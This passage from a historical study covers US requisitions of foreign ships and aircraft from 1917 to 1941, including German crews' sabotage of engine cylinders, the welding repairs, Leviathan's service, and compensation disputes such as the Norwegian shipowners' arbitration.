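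Customs officers now had the ships, but the government had not decided what it could do with them. Past belligerents had often granted enemy merchant ships "days of grace" in which to leave. Britain and France gave Russian ships six weeks in 1854, while Russia gave Japanese ships no more than 48 hours in 1904. The navy's staff paper concluded that doing the same for the German ships would help nobody. Most of them could not move. The crews might sink the others in harbor, and the Allies would capture any that got to sea, or their own crews would wreck them. The paper recommended seizing and using the ships while protecting the interests of their private owners "by suitable measures." The United States had not joined the 1907 Hague convention on enemy merchant ships, but the recommendation was close to the convention's rule that a belligerent could requisition such ships if it paid for them.

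In a joint resolution that Wilson approved on 12 May, Congress authorized him to take "immediate possession and title" of any vessel in American jurisdiction that had belonged, wholly or partly, to an enemy national when it arrived. A German company therefore could not have saved a ship by selling it to a neutral buyer after it arrived. The resolution did not promise payment, but it required the navy to appoint a board to determine what each ship was worth when taken, and it made the board's findings evidence for any later claim. For the next eleven years, the owners could not be sure whether the United States had requisitioned their ships or confiscated them.

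The trade magazine Marine Review (1917) reported that officials expected Germany to protest under a treaty of 1828 but saw no valid ground for it. The resolution left out the Virgin Islands, which the United States had just bought from Denmark, because the purchase treaty required an exception.

Wilson used the power on 30 June, in Executive Order 2651, which told the United States Shipping Board, a federal agency, to take possession of the ships and title to them. The board was already hiring some of them out. Around the start of June it had announced single-trip charters for six ships that the order later named: Maia and Armenia to France, Portonia and Nassovia to Russia, and Clara Mennig and Pisa to Italy. The board followed stricter formalities for Vaterland. On 11 July it instructed an agent to go aboard, take possession in the board's name and fix a copy of his instructions to a conspicuous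 part of the ship. He swore three days later that he had done so.

Sources differ on the number of ships, partly because they counted different ones. A cable of 7 April in the Marlborough Express' *Enemy Ships Seized* (1917) reported ninety German ships totaling 630,000 tons. The executive order, as reproduced by The American Presidency Project, lists 84 ships and three lighters (harbor barges) but omits some ships that the government already held, including Liebenfels. In February 1918 Marine Review (1918) gave a higher figure of 109 ships and nearly 700,000 tons, which probably includes Austrian vessels. The Shipping Board was repairing several Austrian vessels in the summer of 1917. The United States could not yet have taken them under the resolution, because it did not go to war with Austria-Hungary until December. The board may have bought them, since its statement mentioned purchased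 ships as well as seized ones. Middaugh's *History of the Bureau of Engineering During World War I* (2017) also counts more than a hundred ships, German and Austro-Hungarian together.

### What the crews broke

Most of the damage was to the engines. In the usual marine steam engine of the time, steam expanded through a series of cylinders, from a small high-pressure one to a very large low-pressure one, and drove a piston in each. The cylinders were made of cast iron, which is brittle, so men with heavy tools could break them, and even a small hole would let the steam out.

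The German engineers broke large pieces out of the cylinder walls and threw them overboard, so that nobody could fit the fragments back together. They also damaged valve chests, pump casings and steam nozzles. Some of the damage was hidden, and the officer in charge of the repairs ordered his men to examine every piece of machinery and piping.

The normal remedy was a new cylinder. A foundry would have to make a full-size pattern, cast the part and machine it, and the old cylinder had to come out of the ship before the new one could go in. Many of the ships' builders were in Germany and out of reach, though Harland & Wolff in Belfast had built some of the liners. Marine Review estimated that traditional repair methods would take 18 months or more. According to *The Road to France*, an account of the army's wartime transport, the army had no reason to count on many of the damaged liners within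 a year at best. It chose its first troopships from American merchant vessels instead.

The German engineers knew their equipment better than anyone else and controlled it until the host country took over, advantages that the operators of an AI data center would share. Breaking the cylinders seems to have been a sensible choice, because it left a ship useless at sea but still afloat, and her owner could repair her after the war. Sinking a ship at the pier was cruder and, in the case of the freighter Liebenfels, less effective. Army engineers raised her, the Charleston yard repaired her, and she entered American naval service as USS Houston on 3 July 1917, before any of the big liners. The crew of the German cruiser Cormoran, interned at Guam, blew up their ship and permanently denied her to the Americans.

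### Patches and welds

The repairers saved time by mending the broken cylinders. Railroads had been welding cracked iron parts for years, and the navy brought in people who knew the work. The missing pieces lay at the bottom of the harbor, so the repairers began by surveying each hole. Draftsmen drew the missing piece, pattern makers made a pattern from the drawing, and a foundry cast a patch to fit.

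In New York harbor, where 31 ships needed repair, the welders used electricity. They had the patches made of steel because the electric process joined steel to cast iron more readily than iron to iron. According to Marine Review, they beveled the edges of the break and screwed steel studs into the sound iron along it to give the new metal something to grip. Then they filled the gap gradually, hammering the weld with air-driven tools. The hammering packed the metal, closed its pores and exposed brittle spots, which they cut out and filled again. The repair was weakest where the weld met the old iron. One cylinder leaked there repeatedly, and the repairers tested it four times before they passed it as tight.

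At the Norfolk navy yard, welders preferred an oxy-acetylene flame because it let them join iron to iron with an iron filling rod, without studs. The work was otherwise more awkward, since they had to take the cylinders out of the ships, carry them to the workshops and heat the castings before starting. The molten metal ran so freely that the surface of the weld had to stay level, so the yard built a cradle that could hold and turn a whole cylinder while a welder worked around a crack.

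Welding broken parts instead of casting new ones saved a great deal of time and money. Replacing two broken cylinders on one ship would have cost an estimated $32,000 and taken 10 to 12 months. Electric welders repaired them in 52 hours for $2,600. On the liner George Washington, welding cost $15,000, compared with an estimated $65,000 for replacement, and saved six months.

These figures come from a wartime article in Marine Review about a "contest between Prussian vandalism and American constructive genius". The article includes a conversation between a German captain and his chief engineer that no American reporter could have heard. It calls the repairs daring and new to the marine world, then says ten pages later that they involved no new principle. Both statements can be true if the method was old on the railroads but new in ships. The prices for individual jobs are specific enough to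 be credible, but the article compares each one with an estimate for work that was never done, and an editor looking for a triumph would have picked the best examples. Welding was also only part of the repair bill. The New York World reported in January 1918 that repairing the willful damage had cost millions of dollars.

The magazine's broader claims are harder to accept. It said that all 109 ships were at work on the Atlantic by Thanksgiving 1917 and that sabotage had not delayed any of them at all, because fitting them out would have taken as long as the repairs. But the freighter Camilla Rickmers did not join the navy until 5 January 1918, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seized German Ship*. A German submarine sank the ship, by then renamed Ticonderoga, that September, killing more than 200 men. Sabotage may also have delayed the first freighters, which might have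 sailed in April or May 1917 if their engines had been intact.

Still, other reports from 1917 support the claim that most of the ships came back quickly. A survey preserved in the Maritime History of the Great Lakes archive predicted that 71 of them would be ready within five months, with only the great liners taking longer. In early June the Shipping Board announced that several steamers were ready and that it was finishing most of its repairs ahead of schedule. Five sailing ships on the Pacific coast were already earning money because they had no engines that could be wrecked. Much of this speed came from the foundries, navy yards, and borrowed railroad welders already available around American harbors, and a country without that industry would have found the broken cylinders much harder to repair. The navy had also proposed giving the repairs priority over all new construction.

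### Vaterland becomes Leviathan

On 11 July 1917, in his *Memorandum to Naval Departments*, Daniels ordered sixteen of the liners into naval service as troop transports. Vaterland was first on the list. According to the history compiled by her navy crew, the Shipping Board had been trying to get her ready since the spring, but after nearly three months she had not left the dock. The crew may have judged the civilians harshly. The navy commissioned her on 25 July and renamed her Leviathan in September.

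She ran on turbines, in which steam spins bladed wheels, so she had none of the large cylinders that crews had smashed on other ships. Her plumbing caused much of the trouble that her American crew remembered. The plans had disappeared, and the crew believed the Germans had destroyed them. Someone had cut lead water pipes behind the paneling and squeezed the ends shut, or removed whole sections. The Americans had to trace the pipes through the largest passenger ship in the German fleet without a drawing, and when they first turned on the water, it flooded many of her compartments. On her trial voyage to Cuba that November, some of the officers' cabins had about fourteen inches of water in them.

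Her German crew had numbered 1,200, but the navy put 2,240 people aboard, including gun crews, trainees and extra men to load coal. She took her first troops to Liverpool in December, eight months after the seizure. According to the ship reference site Shipscribe, further repairs kept her from returning until mid-February 1918. Britain had put Agincourt into service in about three weeks, but that ship was new, undamaged and still with her builders.

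Once Leviathan was running, she could hold twenty knots across the Atlantic in almost any weather, and she once made the round trip in under seventeen days, including two spent taking on coal. By the Armistice in November 1918 she had made ten crossings with troops. According to her crew's history, she landed 110,591 of them in Europe, about a twentieth of the American force there. In the same book Daniels gives 98,000, perhaps because he was counting only fighting men. By either count, she was the most valuable ship in the seizure. After the Armistice she brought tens of thousands of soldiers home.

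The other liners did similar work, and submarines sank two of them, President Lincoln and Cincinnati. The seizure gave the United States a fleet of large passenger ships when it had an army to move and little time to build transports.

### What the owners received

Germany had lost the war by the time its shipowners could press their claims, and Congress was in no hurry to settle them. Its peace resolution of 2 July 1921 let the United States keep seized German property until Germany had made suitable provision for American claims against it, many of them from people who had suffered losses in the war. The shipowners therefore had to wait for an arrangement that would satisfy both them and the American claimants.

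In the Settlement of War Claims Act of March 1928, the U.S. Congress (1928) created an American tribunal, the War Claims Arbiter, to decide what the government owed German nationals for ships, a radio station and patents. No treaty required Congress to do this. The act capped the total at $100 million, less the tribunal's expenses and anything the government had already paid for the property.

The act's formula for valuing the ships was unfavorable to the owners. The arbiter had to determine what each ship was worth to her owner, in her existing condition, just before the government took exclusive possession under the 1917 resolution. If a crew had smashed their ship's engines, the owner could claim only for the damaged ship. The arbiter also had to consider that the owner could not have used, chartered or sold her until the war formally ended in 1921. Vaterland's enormous value to the American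 army did not count. The owners did receive simple interest of 5 percent a year from July 1921.

Only private owners of merchant ships could collect. If the German government or the former ruling family owned a share in a vessel, the arbiter credited that share against Germany's debts. A March 1929 cable in Papers Past's *Confiscated Ships* reports that he rejected claims for the two Philadelphia raiders, both former liners, and for the scuttled Liebenfels.

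The arbiter, James W. Remick, announced his ship awards in 1930. TIME's *The Cabinet Ship Bill* gives the total as $74,243,000 for 94 ships, including $38.8 million for the Hamburg-American Line and $27.3 million for North German Lloyd. The award for Vaterland was $13,688,000. These sums must include interest, because the total is higher than the $63.2 million that a Senate report later gave as the principal of all the awards, including those for patents and the radio station. Subtracting seven and a half years of interest at 5 percent leaves about $54 million for the ships, of which just under $10 million was for Vaterland. A new liner of her class would have cost $30 million at the time of the award.

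The owners did not receive even this in full. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *To Amend Settlement of War Claims Act of 1928, as Amended* (1934), Congress appropriated about $86 million for the awards but paid it into a common account from which Americans with claims against Germany also drew. About half went to the Americans. The German owners of ships, patents and the radio station received $43.4 million, half of what the arbiter had awarded them with interest to the end of 1928. The rest was to follow over many years as Germany paid its own debts into the account.

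By the spring of 1934 Germany had stopped making the principal payments, and the committee recommended withholding the balance until they resumed. Congress agreed that June. Including interest since 1928, the United States then owed the German claimants $59.4 million. The claimants had still done better than the Ottoman Empire, which was neutral when Britain took its battleships. The Turkish government that replaced it gave up the claim at Lausanne without compensation.

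## The United States takes ships ordered or owned by neutrals and allies, 1917–1922

On 3 August 1917, four months after seizing enemy German ships in its ports, the United States took some four hundred unfinished merchant ships in its own yards. European buyers had ordered more than half of the tonnage. Most of the foreign orders came from Britain, which was fighting on the American side, and Norway, which was neutral. In March 1918 the government also took 87 ships from the neutral Netherlands. Norway took its complaint to international arbitration, and in 1922 a tribunal decided what the United States owed foreign buyers whose orders it had taken before delivery.

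### The order of 3 August 1917

When the United States entered the war, its shipyards were working near capacity, mostly on foreign orders. Norwegians had been placing orders since July 1915, and the British government had added its own early in 1917, as submarines sank more ships. William Denman, the first chairman of the Shipping Board, complained to the British Foreign Secretary, Arthur Balfour, that Britain would end the war owning a large merchant fleet built in America.

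An act of 15 June 1917 allowed the president to requisition any ship, finished or not, and any contract to build one. The government had to pay just compensation. An owner who rejected its figure would receive 75 percent of it and could sue for more. Norway objected that compensation was hardly just if the government withheld, without interest, a quarter of what it admitted owing. In July President Wilson passed his powers over unfinished ships to the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a government-owned company that the Shipping Board had set up in April.

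In a short telegram to the shipyards, *The General Manager of the Emergency Fleet Corporation (Capps) to the Owners*, Capps (1917) requisitioned every powered cargo or passenger ship above 2,500 tons deadweight (the weight a ship can carry), along with its materials and machinery. The United States Shipping Board (1917) counted 413 ships totaling about 2.9 million tons. Other official counts are 403 and 437, probably because officials disagreed about which contracts to include when the yard had not yet laid a keel.

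Officials at first presented the order as a way to speed up construction. Stevens reported in *The Vice Chairman of the United States Shipping Board (Stevens)* that he had telephoned the British and Norwegian envoys that day and told them the order would not affect the final disposition of foreign-ordered ships or the rights of contract holders. Neither had protested. Frank Polk, the acting Secretary of State, gave his approval on the same basis in the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chairman of the Shipping Board*. He saw no international objection to taking over the ships' construction "merely for the purpose of expediting their completion", provided that the government paid for any losses. Colombia and Argentina had only one ship each on order, and a Shipping Board official had told Polk that the Board could leave those two out if anyone objected.

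Two months later the Board decided to keep the ships. It argued that Congress had meant to create an American fleet, and that a country making so great an effort was entitled to serve the Allied cause under its own flag. It made an exception for four foreign-ordered ships that had been almost finished in August. American buyers got better terms. They could take back title to a completed ship if they repaid the cost of finishing it, let the Board use it until six months after the war, and dropped their claims. On 4 October Stevens proposed a similar arrangement for the Norwegians, through American companies they would form, but no other Board member seconded his motion.

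Finishing the ships caused little trouble. The American workers already building them understood the work and kept to the same plans, while the Fleet Corporation paid the remaining instalments. The German liners, by contrast, had needed welders to make them usable. The yards delivered 49 requisitioned ships in 1917 and 248 in 1918.

### Britain protests and gives way

Britain had objected even before the telegram went out, because the Board was already planning to take finished ships. *The British Ambassador (Spring Rice) to the Secretary of State* describes how Britain had handled the same problem. It had finished the merchant ships that its allies had on order in British yards and handed them over. It had chartered those ordered by neutrals until six months after the war, at rates that left about five times the profit allowed on British ships, and the neutrals had kept ownership. Britain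 had been much less scrupulous with foreign warships in 1914, including two of Norway's.

His stronger argument was that the war had destroyed more than four million gross tons of British shipping, while the American merchant fleet had grown. But Britain had already weakened its position in May, when Balfour told Denman that his government would not stand in the way if the United States found that it needed to own the ships. Balfour (1917), in *Arthur James Balfour to Walter Hines Page*, a letter of 16 August to the American ambassador, asked for the ships, saying that Britain could not easily get through the coming months without them, but added that "we shall not press the point".

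Edward Hurley, who had replaced Denman, answered through the State Department on 7 September (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*). He said that the United States had to supply an army across 3,000 miles of ocean, that nobody could predict how many ships submarines would sink, and that American soldiers came first. He did give back the War Sword, a finished ship at San Francisco that the Cunard Line had already paid for.

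Cunard meanwhile tried to keep its other contracts in force by offering the builders their next instalments. Capps ordered it to stop and said it would get no refund or other settlement until it released the builders from their obligation to deliver the ships. A buyer that kept paying might have demanded its ships after the war, and Capps wanted to rule that out.

On 26 October the British government accepted the requisition "without question". *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* also reports the government's warning that, without the new ships, Britain could no longer supply France and Italy as it had been doing, so they would turn to the United States. Britain asked to keep the oil tankers because its navy was relying on them for fuel. The British were right that changing the owner added nothing to the Allies' total shipping. Faster construction might add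 something, but the yards could have worked faster with the British still owning the ships. By taking title, the United States gained the power to decide what the ships would carry, and a merchant fleet when the war ended.

### The Dutch ships, March 1918

The United States preferred to bargain for neutral countries' finished ships. It controlled exports of food and other supplies that the northern neutrals needed, and offered them export licences in return for charters. Norway chartered out about 614,000 tons of steamers, despite its quarrel over the unfinished ships. Sweden and Denmark made similar agreements.

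The agreement with the Netherlands failed. According to the United States Shipping Board's *Second Annual Report* (1918), a temporary agreement of January 1918 would have given the Board short charters on 460,000 tons of Dutch shipping. The United States would release supplies, and part of the fleet would carry relief to Belgium and goods for Switzerland. For each ship that sailed to the Netherlands with Belgian relief, another was to leave for America. The Board had chartered about 300,000 tons when the Dutch, under heavy German pressure, could not keep their side of the agreement.

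On 20 March 1918 Wilson ordered the navy to take the Dutch ships that the war effort required. He relied on the act of June 1917 and on angary, a belligerent's right to requisition neutral property. The navy took 87 ships of 533,746 deadweight tons, in ports as far apart as Puerto Rico and the Philippines. Britain requisitioned the Dutch ships in its own ports. The Dutch government protested that angary could not justify taking a neutral's merchant fleet wholesale, but it had no way to recover the ships while the war lasted.

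The Americans then had to find crews. They had no claim under angary on the 2,934 Dutch, colonial and Chinese seamen aboard, so they replaced everyone from deck hand to master. Many of the ships also needed repairs, and most needed gun mounts and quarters for gunners. The Board called the speed of the work an achievement but did not say how many weeks it took. It treated the seamen as guests, paid their wages until they got home, and gave them an extra month's pay for losing their jobs. By early July, all but three of those who wanted to go home had sailed.

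The cargoes were harder to settle. Twenty-one of the ships carried goods belonging or consigned to Dutch subjects, and a single cargo could be worth $2 million. Merchants and banks across the Netherlands and its colonies held the documents of title, and some faced serious financial trouble if nobody paid them. The Board forwarded what it could on other vessels and covered the extra cost. For goods that could not reach the Netherlands, it first offered the price they would have fetched there, less the cost of shipping. For three colonial cargoes, the Board agreed to a lower but simpler figure that the Dutch preferred, based on the value of the goods when they were loaded. Under that arrangement, the United States bore any damage since loading.

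The Board decided that an owner whose ship it took by force should do at least as well as any owner who had chartered one willingly. The United States would bear the risks and nearly all the expenses. If a ship was lost, the government would replace it after the war or pay for it, whichever the owner chose. The Board announced these terms quickly and believed they had done much to calm the Dutch owners. It was judging its own work, but it had reason to care about Dutch opinion because it would have to keep dealing with neutral shipowners. The surviving ships went back to their owners after the war.

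### Norway goes to arbitration

The Norwegian buyers had no such prospect. In July 1917 their minister in Washington had agreed with Polk that neither side would change anything until a special mission led by the polar explorer Fridtjof Nansen arrived. The mission proposed that the United States use the ships until six months after the war and then return them. Hurley refused on 6 October. When Nansen, still treating the requisition as temporary, asked about insurance in December, Hurley replied that the United States had taken the ships "completely and permanently".

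Most of the other foreign buyers eventually settled. Fifteen Norwegian claims remained, and in June 1921 the American and Norwegian governments agreed to submit them to three arbitrators: an American, a Norwegian, and, as president, the Swiss lawyer James Vallotton. The tribunal in *Norwegian Shipowners’ Claims* (1922) sat at The Hague under the Permanent Court of Arbitration. It had to decide according to "the principles of law and equity", by majority if necessary, and its decision would be final.

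The buyers had been paying the builders in instalments as work progressed. Some contracts made the buyer part owner of the ship in proportion to what had been paid. Others made the hull the buyer's property at every stage, subject to the builder's claim for unpaid money, and at least one let the buyer remove the ship and finish it elsewhere if the builder stopped work. By the time of the requisition the Norwegians had paid almost $2.5 million. The Fleet Corporation never reimbursed them or the builders for this money. It paid the yards only the balance, so it got each ship at a discount equal to the Norwegian instalments.

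The United States accepted that it owed some compensation but argued that it had taken only "physical property", meaning the hulls, the materials, and orders for more materials. On this view the Norwegians still had their contracts, and the requisition had only prevented the builders from performing them, a kind of indirect loss that American law did not compensate. One American expert thought that the contracts had been suspended until the government released the yards in 1919, and that the buyers could then have resumed them. The argument mattered because most of the value lay in the contracts. A contract at a price fixed in 1916 was very valuable in the autumn of 1917, even if the yard had not yet cut any steel for the ship.

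The tribunal rejected the American argument mainly because of the Corporation's own letters. The letter that followed the August telegram expressly requisitioned contracts, plans and payments as well as ships, and promised compensation for all of them. The Corporation told the yards to finish the work according to the existing contracts. It demanded a bill of sale for each completed ship and wrote to the Norwegians as the owners of contracts it had taken over. It had taken the buyer's place, along with the benefit of his instalments, and had freed the builder from any duty to him. The tribunal concluded that the United States had taken the contracts "both in fact and in law".

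The tribunal also held that the contracts were property. The Fifth Amendment to the American Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and both sides agreed that "property" covers every kind of interest in a thing, so it included a buyer's contractual rights as well as the physical ship. The tribunal found that international law required payment too. A private shipbuilder could tell his customer that a government had made delivery impossible, but the United States could not use that excuse against Norway, because it had itself prevented delivery.

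The tribunal accepted that the United States could lawfully commandeer shipyards, labor and steel in the wartime emergency, even if this meant taking foreign contracts. But it saw no sufficient reason for the United States to keep the ships after the peace treaty with Germany in June 1919, especially as the Corporation had begun returning other requisitioned ships to their former owners that February.

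Norway asked for the same treatment as the Dutch shipowners, who had lost only the use of their vessels. The tribunal did not entirely agree, because the Dutch ships had been finished and flying the Dutch flag, while the Norwegians' ships were still under construction. The flag had also mattered in the Ottoman case, where British officials hurried to secure Sultan Osman before her crew could raise the Ottoman flag.

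### Pricing a contract in a rising market

The tribunal first had to choose a valuation date, because prices rose throughout 1917. The United States proposed 3 August. The tribunal held that the requisition had bound the builders from that date, but had taken effect against the Norwegians only on 6 October, when Hurley told Nansen that the Board was keeping title. Some Norwegians had resold their contracts at higher prices after the August order, but the tribunal did not let those resales raise the compensation.

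The tribunal then considered two methods of calculating compensation. Under the first, the United States would pay for the use of the ships during the war and for damages from July 1919, when it should have returned them. Under the second, it would pay the full value of the property as of 6 October 1917, as if it had destroyed the property that day. The tribunal compared the results and awarded what it considered the fair market value. It refused to rely on speculative prices, but it also gave little weight to the low prices and charter rates that governments had imposed. The award lists many other factors, among them the original price, the payments made, the reputation of the yard and the promised delivery date, without showing how much each counted.

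One clear step in the tribunal's calculation was to deduct the instalments that the buyer had not yet paid. Suppose he had ordered a ship for $1 million and paid $300,000, and such ships were selling for $2 million when the government took his. A refund would give him $300,000, but his contract was worth $1.3 million, because he could get a $2 million ship by paying another $700,000.

The award gives no contract price for any of the real ships, but it allows a rough estimate for Hull 92, a 7,500-ton steamer that a Seattle yard contracted to build in the spring of 1916. The brokers collected their fee alongside the builder's instalments and had received 40 percent of it, so the buyers had probably paid about 40 percent of the ship's price. If the American offer of $346,900 was close to what the buyers had paid, the full price was a little under $900,000. In the spring of 1918 the United States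 Shipping Board agreed to buy Japanese ships, finished or nearly so, for $212.50 to $265 a ton. At those rates a 7,500-ton ship would have cost between $1.6 million and $2 million. The tribunal awarded $2,065,000 for Hull 92, including five years' interest.

The two sides' approaches differed most for ships on which little or no work had been done. The awards below include interest for the five years from October 1917, while the American offers are the sums the United States acknowledged it owed.

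| Claim | State of the ship | American offer | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Delivery expected in December 1917 | $1,184,700 | $2,890,000 |
| 4 (Hull 92) | On order since spring 1916 | $346,900 | $2,065,000 |
| 13, 14 and 15 | Keels never laid | $22,260 each | $205,000 each |
| All fifteen | | $2,679,220 | $11,995,000 |

The buyers of the three ships that were never begun had lost little besides a contract. They received about nine times the American offer, but less than half of what they had claimed. The tribunal considered some claims excessive and some buyers imprudent, and it criticized the conduct of Christoffer Hannevig, a shipbuilder who had sold contracts to some of the buyers. It also refused to grant the compound interest included in Norway's claims, which came to about $18 million for all fifteen ships.

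### Payment under protest

The American arbitrator, Chandler Anderson, thought his colleagues had exceeded their authority. The rules did not let him file a dissent, so he stayed away when they announced the award. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, disliked the award almost as much. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to President Harding*, he called it "confused, poorly reasoned", and complained that it did not properly explain how the tribunal had reached its figures. The complaint was fair, since nobody could recalculate the sums from the reasons given. He also objected that the tribunal had decided for itself when the American emergency ended. He thought the United States could keep what it had taken for as long as it saw fit, provided it paid.

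Hughes nevertheless advised paying. The United States had promised to treat the award as final, and refusing would damage its influence when it wanted other countries to respect arbitration. Overturning the award might also have left the United States worse off, because Norway could then raise the question of whether the seizures violated a treaty still in force between the two countries. The treaty forbade either country to seize the other's ships, merchandise or "effects" for any public or private purpose. Stevens had decided in August 1917 that it did not cover unfinished ships, and the United States had later persuaded Norway to keep the question out of the arbitration. The United States had itself relied on a similar treaty when Spain seized American property in Cuba, and had argued in 1896 that even an offer of compensation did not make such a seizure lawful.

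In late February 1923 the United States paid $12,239,052, including interest since the award. The Press Association's *Commandeered Ships* reported that the United States refused, in an accompanying note, to accept the decision as a binding precedent. It objected that the decision placed a heavier burden on a government that took neutrals' property.

A foreign buyer whose order is taken by a government before delivery can still use the tribunal's reasoning to claim the market value of his contract rather than just a refund of his deposits. But the award is of little help in getting the goods themselves. Norway asked only for money, and the tribunal declined to say whether Norway could have demanded the ships during the war. The ruling also depended on how the Fleet Corporation had treated the contracts. If it had left them alone and only told the yards to build other ships first, the American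 argument about indirect loss would have been much harder to answer.

The Norwegians also needed a government willing to pursue their claims, because no investment treaty let them bring a case against the United States themselves. They waited more than five years for the money. British buyers had little reason to expect similar help from the British government, which had accepted the requisition as necessary to get an American army to France.

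## Aircraft, submarines and destroyers ordered abroad, 1939–1941

The United States was still neutral in 1940 and 1941 when it took combat aircraft that Sweden and Thailand had bought, and merchant ships whose owners lived in German-occupied Denmark. It had already been at war when it requisitioned ships that Norwegian buyers had ordered in 1917. Britain took over submarines and destroyers that Turkey had ordered after entering the war in September 1939, but delivered half of them before the war ended because it wanted Turkey as a partner.

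### Sweden's aircraft

Sweden had placed large orders with American factories, which sold more combat aircraft abroad between 1938 and 1941 than any other country's, according to HistoryNet. The Aeroseum museum's *The Swedish Air Force before World War 2* reports that Seversky, a Long Island manufacturer, delivered 60 single-seat fighters and that another 60 were still in the United States when exports stopped. Sweden also bought 52 of the company's two-seat fighter-bombers but received only two, according to Avrosys' *B 6*. The Evening Post's *144 Planes for Sweden* (1940) reported that in February 1940 Sweden ordered 144 Vanguards, a new fighter from the Californian company Vultee, for $9 million.

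The US Army was also short of aircraft. Its official history, hosted by ibiblio, describes how British and French orders first used up the factories' spare capacity and then cut into production for the Army's Air Corps. On 2 July 1940 Congress let the president prohibit or limit exports of military equipment, and of the machinery for making it, when national defense required. President Roosevelt quoted this provision the same day in *Proclamation No. 2413* (1940).

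The export controls gave the Army no right to use the planes. Roosevelt (1940) explained in *Statement on Requisitioning Munitions and Equipment* that title had often already passed to a foreign buyer. Some buyers did not want to sell in the United States, and others were agents with no legal authority to sell. He was especially concerned about machine tools, which American arms factories badly needed.

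An act of 10 October 1940 let the president requisition goods whose export the government had already stopped. Under his regulations (Federal Register, 1940), the secretaries of War and the Navy, acting through a joint munitions board, decided whether national defense required a particular item. The Administrator of Export Control then sent someone to take possession and leave a receipt. Afterwards he held a hearing on the item's "fair and just value", at which the owner could give evidence, and sent his recommendation to the president.

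The same Administrator had already refused the export licence. An owner could dispute the price, but the regulations gave him no hearing on whether the Army needed his goods. They also left open whether the price should be based on what the goods would fetch abroad or only in the United States, which they could not leave without a licence. The board could sell what it took, so the government could requisition a plane from one foreign buyer and sell it to another.

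The Waikato Times' *Another New Law* (1940) reported that the act would allow Washington to "repossess" 100 planes consigned to Sweden, although the American government had never owned them. Another wire report, Papers Past's *Pacific Defence*, reported that about 100 dive-bombers built for Sweden were going to England and that 75 were already in crates. The figure of about 100 is close to the 110 undelivered Severskys, but those went to the US Army.

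The Army had no use for the 50 two-seaters as fighter-bombers and turned them into advanced trainers. It sent most of the single-seat fighters to the Philippines, where American pilots had to get used to metric instruments with Swedish labels. They could still fly the planes, but poor performance was a bigger problem. After Japan attacked in December 1941, the fighters faced better and more numerous Japanese aircraft, and Aeroseum records that all of them were eventually destroyed. The United States took over the Vanguard order when Vultee had barely begun building the planes, and most of them went to China.

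Sweden bought Italian aircraft instead, which the museum rates as second class. It also designed its own fighter around an unlicensed copy of an American engine. This was a sensible response for a neutral country that expected to be cut off from foreign suppliers, and the American industry lost a customer as a result.

### Thailand's planes at Manila

Thailand came closer to receiving its aircraft. Ten light bombers from North American Aviation were on their way to Bangkok when officials in Washington ordered them unloaded at Manila, then American territory. The wire report of the unloading is dated 10 October, the day Roosevelt approved the requisition act and five days before he issued the regulations. The Army also took six fighters that the same company had built for Thailand.

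As a neutral, the United States could not invoke angary, so it relied on its own statute and on the fact that the planes were within its jurisdiction. The Swedish planes were still in the United States, where they had been built, while the Thai bombers were only in transit, like the Zamora's copper. The official reason was American defense needs, but Washington may also have worried about which side would end up with the bombers, since Thailand was pressing France for territory in Indochina that autumn and Japan was courting the Thai government.

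The State Department soon considered using the planes to help supply China. *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations (Hornbeck)* records that the Secretary of State wanted to get some planes there quickly. He preferred to send aircraft from American stocks and replace them with the 16 Thai planes. If that was impossible, he wanted to sell the Thai planes to the Chinese. In the end the Army kept them, using the fighters as trainers and the bombers in the Philippines.

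Payment took much longer than the requisition. In July 1941, nine months after the requisition, Grant, the American minister in Bangkok, asked Washington to telegraph him as soon as it settled the Thai claim. He hoped the news would counteract an "enormous amount of unfavorable publicity" in the Thai press (Grant, 1941, *The Minister in Thailand (Grant) to the Secretary of State*). In October, his successor still did not know whether anyone had paid.

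In *The Minister in Thailand (Peck) to the Secretary of State*, Peck, the succeeding minister, wanted to repair the damage by selling Thailand some aircraft. The Thai military had asked for 24 Brewster Buffalo fighters. Peck's attachés suggested nine, plus three replacements, and he calculated that the compensation, if Thailand had received it, would almost pay for all twelve. He thought the sale would win the "undying friendship" of the country's influential military party. In Washington, the head of the Far Eastern division wrote that the Thai government should be kept "sweet", but doubted that the United States could spare more than one or two planes. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, thought the proposal's value was largely psychological and wanted to weigh it against the needs of Britain, China and Russia.

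Japan had at first been more willing to supply planes. In December 1940 the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Coup in Thailand* (1940) reported that the Thai army had just received 58 Japanese fighters and bombers, more than three times as many planes as the United States had taken. But in October 1941 the Thai foreign minister, pleading with Peck for the 24 American planes, said that Japan had refused to sell any more. He was convinced that the Japanese were about to invade.

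Japan invaded Thailand on 8 December. *Japanese Aircraft In Royal Thai Air Force and Royal Thai Navy Service* describes a brief resistance in which the Thai air force lost 39 men and at least five planes. Thailand signed an alliance with Japan on 21 December. The sixteen requisitioned aircraft would not have stopped the invasion, and the requisition is unlikely to have caused the alliance, since Japanese troops were already in the country. But it did damage American relations with the Thai officers whose goodwill US diplomats most wanted. American officials understood this a year after the requisition, when they had even fewer planes to spare.

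### Idle ships from an occupied country

The United States had left idle German merchant ships alone while it was neutral in the First World War, but in 1941 it was more willing to risk conflict. On 30 March it put German, Italian and Danish ships in its ports under guard. Officials found sabotage on 25 Italian ships and one German ship, according to Papers Past's *Seized Ships*. The government could protect the ships from their crews, but it still needed legal authority to use them.

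After Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940, the owners of the Danish ships could not safely run them, and the British navy might capture them at sea. In March 1941 the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Danish Ships* (1941) reported the first American proposal, under which the Maritime Commission, the federal shipping agency, would charter 35 of the ships and keep them under the Danish flag, so that technically there would be no seizure. On 10 April Roosevelt (1941), in *Message to Congress on Requisitioning Idle Foreign Ships in American Waters*, asked for a broader power, because existing law covered only ships that Americans owned or that yards were building in the United States.

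In *Public Law 101* (1941), Congress authorized the president on 6 June to charter, buy or requisition any foreign merchant ship lying idle in American waters, including those of the Philippines and the Panama Canal Zone, if national defense required it. He could take either the use of a ship or title to it. Owners were to receive just compensation, but the government would first deposit the money with the Treasury, and anyone with a mortgage or other claim on the ship then had six months to sue for a share. The government could therefore take a ship at once, without waiting for the courts to settle competing claims to the money.

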